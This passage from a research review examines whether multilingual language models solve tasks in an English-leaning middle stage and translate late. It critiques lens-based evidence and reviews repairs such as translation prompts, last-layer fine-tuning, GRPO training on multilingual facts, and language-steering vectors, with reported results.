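In Ministral, lenses fitted on texts in different languages disagreed on at least 64% of prompts, compared with at most 10% for lenses fitted on texts in the same language. Tripling the number of texts barely changed the figures for Qwen.

These rates overstate how often cases like London occur, because a different top word is not always a translation. Counting scripts gives a better estimate. On 39 of the 80 prompts, the most common script across Qwen's layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. This split was less frequent with 300 texts per lens. It did not occur on control prompts whose answers look the same in both languages, such as digits.

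The last column of the table shows what the readings have in common. He and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the output matrix, which let them split any word's score into contributions from shared features. In the example, the same feature contributed most to both "London" and 伦敦. When two lenses gave different top words, the same feature still contributed most to both words in 44% of cases in Qwen and about 60% in Ministral.

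The overlap went beyond this one feature. Across all prompts, the full sets of contributions from the English and Chinese lenses had an average cosine similarity of about 0.70, compared with less than 0.10 for different concepts of the same kind. A lens can therefore identify the concept fairly reliably, even though the text it was fitted on determines the language of the word. At the earliest layers tested, however, even the main feature usually differed between the two lenses.

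Gurnee and colleagues describe the text they used to fit the lens as similar to what models see in training. If that text was mostly English, English words would have been likely to appear for a Chinese prompt anyway. They found that ten texts were enough for the lens to do better than the logit lens and the tuned lens. However, a larger sample in the same language would not remove any such bias toward English.

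Wendler, Bafna, Lu and their colleagues used the plain logit lens, so the result does not apply directly to their studies. That lens is not fitted to any text, but it still depends on the model's output matrix, which the training text shaped. The choice of lens can also change the top word. When both were fitted on English text, a Jacobian lens and a simpler relative of the tuned lens gave different top words on 49% to 92% of prompts in Qwen, depending on the layer.

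### What interventions add

The antonym swap is stronger evidence than a lens reading alone. If "big" had appeared only because of the text used to fit the lens, and the model did not use that part of its state, the swap should not have changed the answer from 大 to 长. The model must have used something along the swapped directions to choose its answer.

But the swap does not show that the representation it changed was English. If the middle layer represents the concept of bigness, and both "big" and 大 have lens vectors close to it, swapping either word's vector would change the answer. The natural control is to repeat the swap at the same layers with vectors for 大 and 长 from a lens fitted on Chinese. If the English vectors worked much better, that would strengthen the case for English. Schut et al. and Wu et al. made similar comparisons in their steering tests, with mixed results.

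Lens words can also strongly affect a model's output when they account for only a small part of a state. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of an item in some category and name it. A few lens vectors could express only 6% to 7% of the variance in the item's representation. When they swapped that part for another item's, the new item appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder. So what the lens finds in the middle layers may be important even though Wendler and colleagues measured low token energy there.

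Other interventions do not use the lens. Dumas and colleagues judged the effect of their patching by the words the model wrote. The researchers who switched off attention heads also judged their intervention by the model's output, as Qian and Scherrer mostly did with theirs. Lu and colleagues likewise measured the accuracy gain from their translation vector on final answers.

Interventions can also show that the model does not use a word that the lens finds. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish, and the lens showed the word "Spanish" while the model worked on four kinds of task. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French". Claude answered "French" when asked to name the language, and its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared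 about as often during that task as during the others, so its presence did not show whether the model relied on it.

### Which claims the criticisms affect

The limits of early decoding most weaken the claim that the middle stage runs in English, because the logit lens, the fitted lenses and the cluster probe can all give different languages for the same state. The remaining evidence of a lean towards English does not depend on decoding. It includes the steering results of Schut and colleagues, the English default that Lasnier and colleagues found by switching off heads, and some of the cluster readings in Aya-23 and LLaMA-2. All of this evidence can be explained without assuming that the model holds English words.

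Patching experiments support separate mechanisms for content and wording, which strengthens the claim that a model settles the content first. Where one stage ends and the other begins is less certain. At the same layer, one lens can give "London" and another 伦敦, so whether the target language seems to have taken over depends on the lens. The logit lens probably makes the switch look later than it is, because it can detect a target-language word only once the state is nearly in the right format for output. This delay may partly explain the steep rise that Bafna and colleagues saw in about the last four layers.

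The claim that most failures arise in the last stage hardly depends on which language the lens reads out. Bafna and colleagues accepted the right word in any language except the source language, so they correctly counted a task as solved even if the lens turned a neutral concept into English. Their layers also lie in a range where the English and Chinese lenses often agreed in Qwen3.5-9B, which has 32 layers like their models. The two lenses shared their main feature on at least 70% of prompts at the three layers tested in that range.

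A different objection to their count is that the lens may miss concepts the model has found or reveal ones it does not use. Missed concepts make the translation stage look better than it is. Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens recovered known intermediate words more often than the logit lens, by a substantial margin on multilingual prompts, so the logit lens probably does miss some. Unused concepts make the translation stage look worse than it is. If "cat" is readable in a middle layer but the later layers work from something else, a wrong Marathi word is not a failure to translate "cat".

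Researchers could separate these cases by taking words that a model apparently solved but then got wrong in Marathi, and swapping the answer in the middle layers for a different one, such as "dog" in place of "cat". If the wrong output stays the same, the model was probably not using the right answer that the lens found.

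## Repairs: explicit translation, training and steering

The translation-barrier hypothesis suggests two repairs, and researchers have tried both. Developers can modify a model's last layers, or they can let the model work in English and translate its inputs and outputs.

A repair can work for reasons unrelated to the translation-barrier hypothesis, so success alone is weak evidence for it. The evidence is stronger if the repair acts late in the model, after the task-solving stage, and helps other languages much more than English, which needs no translation. Of the three repairs for factual questions described earlier, the linear shortcut and the recall vector also raised accuracy in English. Only the translation difference vector acted late without improving accuracy in English.

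### Translating the question

An explicit translation pipeline can translate the input, the output, or both. For the input, separate software can translate the question, or the model can write out its own translation before it answers. A lighter variant gives the instructions in English and leaves the question untranslated. For the output, the system translates a finished English answer into the user's language.

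Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *No One Fits All*, compared input-side variants on Global-MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions translated from English. With the native prompt, both the question and the instruction to think step by step were in the same language. With the translation prompt, English instructions told the model to translate the question and the options and then solve the problem. These are some of the scores for DeepSeek-v3.1:

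| Language | Native prompt | Translation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Spanish | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| Hindi | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| Bengali | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| Korean | 36.1 | 84.8 |
| Sinhala | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| Swahili | 71.7 | 79.2 |
| Yoruba | 39.0 | 61.6 |
| Average of all ten languages | 72.5 | 81.7 |

Translation made little difference in well-supported languages but a large difference in Yoruba. The oddly low Korean score probably reflects a fault in one prompt or in how the software extracted the answers. The researchers attribute it to a lack of Korean in the training data, but in a related comparison the score rose from 36.7 to 77.6 with a different Korean prompt that told the model to plan a strategy first. Without Korean, the average gain from translation falls from 9.3 points to 4.9.

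The same comparison suggests that the written translation may not cause the improvement. In Yoruba, the native prompt scored 45.2, the translation prompt scored 64.0, and English instructions with the question left in Yoruba scored 64.4. In Sinhala and Swahili, English instructions alone produced roughly three quarters of the translation prompt's gain. (The paper labels these scores as Llama-3.3-70B, but they are much closer to its DeepSeek results.) If the model could use the Yoruba question without first translating it, much of the loss under the native prompt must come from following instructions or reasoning in Yoruba.

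The translation prompt's gain was also largest, at 14.2 points, on the tenth of questions with the worst translations. Most of these questions were in low-resource languages, where the native prompt did badly, so even a rough translation was an improvement.

Wu and colleagues then trained a small classifier to choose between the two answers for each question, using features such as how much the wording of the answers overlapped with the question. It raised DeepSeek's average from 81.7 to 82.3 but required running the model twice. A perfect classifier would have reached 88.3, though that figure is inflated because two attempts at a multiple-choice question will sometimes include a lucky guess. Asking the model whether to translate worked less well than always translating.

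Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Translation All You Need?*, found that translating prompts into English helped English-centric models on standard language-processing tasks, but native-language prompts did better on culture-related ones. In the Global-MMLU results, however, translation helped at least as much on questions labelled culturally sensitive as on the others. But those questions were first written in English, so they may be about cultures that English text covers well.

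These gains would be expected from any model that works better in English, whether or not its last layers are weak. Global-MMLU answers are single letters, so the model never has to name anything in Yoruba. The results do favour the second alternative, because they show losses that no repair to the final word could recover.

Output-side translation has less evidence behind it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, translating both the question and the short answer made LLaMA-2 much less accurate in Spanish, so translating the answer may introduce the kind of error it is meant to prevent. A cleaner test of the hypothesis would leave the question in the original language and vary only the language of the answer. If a model named the right city more often in English than in Marathi, the difference would measure the accuracy lost on the output side.

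### Agents that translate without being told to

Some models already translate their input explicitly. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) gave AI agents the same tasks in 41 languages and compared the sequences in which they called five tools, including one named Translate. The software recorded the calls without running them.

To allow for randomness, the researchers ran every task twice and divided the similarity between languages by the similarity between two runs in one language:

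retention = similarity across languages / similarity within one language

For Gemma-3-27B, the two similarities were about 0.68 and 0.91. With random sampling switched off, four large models each retained 71% to 73% of their behaviour when the language changed. But unrelated sequences also overlap a good deal, and correcting for this lowers the level to about a fifth.

The agents used Translate more than any other tool on all five public benchmarks that the researchers adapted. They wrote their reasoning almost entirely in unaccented Latin characters, even when the task was in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Removing Translate reduced agreement between languages, especially in the models that used it most. Requiring it raised agreement, and the order of benefit among the four models tested matched the researchers' preregistered prediction. Telling the agents to stop working through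 English had almost no effect, with compliance below 1%.

These interventions show that translation into English shapes what the agents do, but not that it makes them more successful, because the experiment compared actions rather than results. Part of the effect may also arise because two sequences that both start with Translate share a step. The experiment isn't evidence for or against a failure in the last layers. The agents translate the task before they work on it, and a model with perfect last layers might do the same if it had learned most of its skills from English text.

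### Retraining only the last layers

The other approach is to repair the layers that produce the output. In LinguaMap, Tamo and colleagues looked for the layer where the target language becomes more probable than English under the logit lens and where hidden states in different languages begin to diverge. In Qwen-3-32B, both happened around layer 55. They then trained only the last two layers, which hold about 1.5 billion of the model's 32 billion parameters.

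The training data came from 2,500 exam questions on business subjects in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, with a fifth held back for validation. Each question had a correct answer and step-by-step reasoning in the same language. The test used non-business questions from the same benchmark, MMLU. The instructions were in English and told the model to reason and answer in the language of the question. The table shows results, in percent, before training and after one and five passes through the data.

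| Language | Replies in requested language, before | After one pass | Accuracy, before | After one pass | After five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.9 | 100 | 80.8 | 78.9 | 88.5 |
| French | 3.9 | 100 | 74.0 | 76.0 | 85.6 |
| Arabic | 1.0 | 100 | 49.0 | 68.3 | 67.3 |
| Japanese | 28.9 | 100 | 61.5 | 76.0 | 81.7 |
| Hindi | 11.5 | 100 | 49.0 | 27.9 | 47.1 |
| English | 100 | 97.1 | 77.9 | 89.4 | 90.4 |
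| Average | 24.5 | 99.5 | 65.4 | 69.4 | 76.8 |

After just one pass, the model replied in the requested language almost every time. This is good evidence that the last layers can control the output language, and it means the method can repair language confusion with little compute.

The gains in accuracy are weaker evidence. After one pass, accuracy rose by 11.5 points in English and by an average of 2.5 points in the other five languages. After five passes, the gains were similar. The training probably taught the model something useful in every language, such as how to set out its answer.

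The five-pass result may also be partly due to luck, because Tamo and colleagues tried 25 combinations of layers and passes and picked the one that scored best on this kind of test. Nearby settings did far worse. With five passes, training three layers instead of two lowered average accuracy to 40.7%, and training four lowered it to 2.1%.

As a control, the researchers trained randomly chosen layers, and accuracy on MMLU fell to 1.7%. This shows that random layers are a bad choice, but we can't learn much from a broken model about where language control normally happens. Training two neighbouring middle layers gently enough to keep the model working would be a better comparison.

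They also report that hidden states in the middle layers stayed as similar across languages as before. That was bound to happen, since a layer gives the same output for the same prompt if its weights and those of all earlier layers are unchanged.

### The drop in Hindi

The Hindi percentages are based on 104 questions. The model answered 51 correctly before training and 29 after one pass, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. Hindi accuracy stayed below its starting point in all 25 combinations.

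Restricting the training to the last layers doesn't seem to be the cause. In a separate comparison, training the whole model raised Arabic accuracy from 43.6% to 83.3% but slightly lowered Hindi accuracy, from 49.4% to 46.2%. On the reading questions in XQuAD, Hindi scores fell from 46.2 to 30.9 when the researchers trained the last two layers and to 18.6 when they trained the whole model.

A more likely explanation is that answering in the wrong language had helped the model. Before training, it replied in Hindi to only about one in nine Hindi questions. The training made it write out its reasoning in Hindi, and it then chose the right option less often. So the last layers quickly learned to produce Hindi, but the model didn't reason as well in it.

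This fits the translation-barrier hypothesis if the model had the right steps internally and expressed them badly. The model would then read each badly worded step before writing the next, so an error in the last layers could spoil the reasoning itself. But the model may instead reason less well in Hindi. The researchers also capped replies at 512 tokens, and Hindi text often takes more tokens than French, so some replies may have been cut off before they reached an answer.

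Letting the trained model reason in English and write only its conclusion in Hindi would help separate these explanations. The result matters to developers because it shows that a model can reply in the right language 100% of the time while giving users fewer right answers.

### Training on facts in twelve languages

Von Rad and colleagues trained whole models to give the same facts in every language. Their PolyFact dataset has 58,807 facts from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, written as multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. They compared four training methods:

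- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the right answer in each language separately.
- DCO brings the model's probabilities for the answers closer together across languages.
- CM-Align uses the model's English behaviour as the standard for other languages.
- Their version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, lets the model generate answers and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

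In the GRPO version, the model answers each question in all 12 languages. It earns 1 point for each right answer, loses half a point for each answer that isn't among the options, and gets nothing for choosing a wrong option. There is a bonus point if all 12 are right:

R = (number right) − 0.5 × (number not among the options) + (1 if all are right)

Nine right answers, two wrong options and one invalid answer earn 8.5 points, while 12 right answers earn 13. The method compares the rewards for each fact across all the languages, so the model learns most from facts it gets right in some languages and wrong in others.

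The researchers then tested the models on KLAR, where the model has to write the answer itself. The table shows accuracy before training and the change in percentage points, first for languages in the training data and then for ten others.

| | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6 / 13.3 | 47.7 / 35.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +1.3 / −0.3 | +2.8 / +4.1 |
| DCO | +6.3 / +4.0 | −0.6 / +0.1 |
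| CM-Align | +11.8 / +8.9 | +5.6 / +3.2 |
| GRPO | +8.4 / +5.9 | +9.4 / +8.2 |

Using English as the standard worked best for OLMo-2, which was trained mainly on English text. Qwen, which is more multilingual, gained most from GRPO, which gives no language a special role.

Before GRPO, OLMo-2 had never ranked *Londres* first. After it, *Londres* rose from the early layers onward and overtook "London" in the later ones. The overtaking had to happen for the model to answer correctly in Spanish, so it gives little support for the hypothesis. The early rise is more informative and suggests that the training changed more than the last step.

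The error counts support the hypothesis less than the curves do. Most of the improvement came from fewer incoherent answers. GRPO created nearly as many new cases of the right answer in the wrong language as it repaired. Questions about proper names accounted for 73% of the answers that got worse in Spanish and 76% in French. Wikidata often lists the English form of a name under other languages, so the training sometimes rewarded the model for writing the English form.

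English also improved by nearly 11 points, about 17% of its starting score of 62.9, which is more than the average gain across the trained languages. Arabic gained 12.8 points and Chinese 5.4. A general improvement in answering short questions would produce much of this pattern even if translation had not improved.

Von Rad and colleagues came closer to testing the hypothesis when they trained both models on about 235 million tokens of parallel text, mostly from TED talks. If models mainly lack skill at moving between languages, this practice should help. Instead, accuracy on KLAR in the trained languages fell by 7.5 points for OLMo-2 and 8.8 for Qwen. Qwen's accuracy in the other languages fell by 12 points. Multiple-choice scores for OLMo-2 barely changed, so the researchers think the training disrupted how the model writes answers rather than what it knows. The experiment therefore doesn't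 refute the hypothesis, but it shows that training on parallel text is not a simple fix.

### Steering towards a language

Steering needs no retraining. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, built a vector for each language from FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in about 200 languages. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states over all the text in language L to get v_L. Averaging these vectors over all languages gives c, which should contain what the sentences have in common. The difference is the language vector:

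r_L = v_L − c

Suppose there were only two languages, with averages (2, 1) for Spanish and (2, −1) for German. Their mean, c, is (2, 0). Subtracting c from each average removes the shared content and leaves the language vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1).

To make a model answer a Spanish question in German, the researchers add the German vector and subtract the Spanish one, scaled to a fixed strength α:

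h′ = h + α (r_German − r_Spanish) / |r_German − r_Spanish|

They do this at every layer and for every token except the first. On questions that asked for a reply in a different language from the prompt, the share of lines in the requested language rose from 33.1% to 93.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The share of correct answers rose from 16.6% to 25.4%, counting only answers in the requested language.

Replies in the requested language nearly tripled, but correct answers rose by only half. In Swahili, Llama's language score rose from 38.6% to 72.4%, while correct answers fell from 22.2% to 13.1%. Correct answers also fell in Basque, but by less. These declines resemble the Hindi result in LinguaMap, although correct Swahili answers rose in the other two models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. A version of the method trained on 4,400 translated examples raised Llama's average accuracy to 40.6%.

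Sterz and colleagues also left out one layer at a time in Qwen 2.5 to see where steering matters. Leaving out layer 1 or 2 lowered the score most. Leaving out a layer from 22 to 27, near the end of the model, also lowered it noticeably, while the middle layers mattered less. The effect of the late layers fits the idea of a translation stage, but a repair confined to them would miss the two layers with the largest effect. Early steering may work partly by changing how the model processes the prompt.

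### Steering too hard

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, applied much stronger steering at single layers. For each pair of languages, Srivastav compared hidden states for translated sentences and chose the direction that best separated the two languages. Adding a multiple of this direction changed the output language in all seven models, while a random vector of the same size had almost no effect.

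Strong steering in the late layers damaged the text in all 20 combinations of model and steering direction that Srivastav tested at every layer. The damage typically began about three quarters of the way through the model, and the usual sign was repetition. A test of Qwen 3.5-2B on 200 school science questions shows how much the strength matters:

| | No intervention | Prompt asking for Chinese | Moderate steering | Strong steering |
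|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.0% | 85.5% | 80.5% | 0% |
| Valid answers | 100% | 99.0% | 87.0% | 0% |
| Reasoning in Chinese | 0% | 70.5% | 98.0% | 100% |

With moderate steering, 92.5% of the valid answers were correct, so most of the loss came from badly formatted replies. With strong steering, all the replies were in Chinese and none were usable.

One likely reason is the rescaling step before the output matrix. For example, if a state has 2 units of content and 1 of language, and steering adds 30 units of language, the state becomes (2, 31), which rescales to about (0.09, 1.41). Almost no content is left to determine which Chinese word the model should write, and few layers remain to restore the balance. ReCoVeR avoids this by adding a small vector many times.

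Steering towards English was easier than steering away from it in all eight comparisons that involved English. In Qwen 3.5-9B, steering from Chinese to English succeeded for 82.5% of outputs, but steering from English to Chinese succeeded for only 6.6%. Between Chinese and Spanish, neither direction was consistently easier. This agrees with the English default that other researchers found in attention heads.

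Steering succeeded, as expected if a model represents language and content in partly separate directions. The hypothesis requires that separation, but so do several rival accounts. The experiments also involved only English, Chinese and Spanish, which the models write well. They show that a model can change the language and keep the content when it has the words, but the hypothesis is mainly about cases where it fails to find them.

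### Making an English prompt give German answers

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* steered in the opposite direction, asking Gemma 3 12B questions in English and trying to make it give the answers it would give in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Many of the questions had more than one acceptable answer, such as the nationality of someone with two passports.

The simplest method was to tell the model to answer from the perspective of someone from the target culture. This moved its answers towards the target in eight of nine comparisons and did little harm elsewhere. Steering vectors also worked in eight of nine, but they disrupted answers about ordinary facts that needed no correction. With one Bulgarian vector, results got worse for 182 of these facts and better for 36.

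The difference was larger on questions about everyday customs. Without intervention, the model chose the answer typical of the target culture 32.7% of the time. The instruction raised this to 86.0%, while steering raised it only to 33.3%.

The paper concludes that inconsistency between languages comes at least partly from which answer the model selects. The prompts and answers were all in English, so a weak translation stage can't explain why the answers changed. Some of the differences between a model's English and German answers therefore arise earlier, in what the prompt leads the model to retrieve, and repairing the last layers would not remove them.
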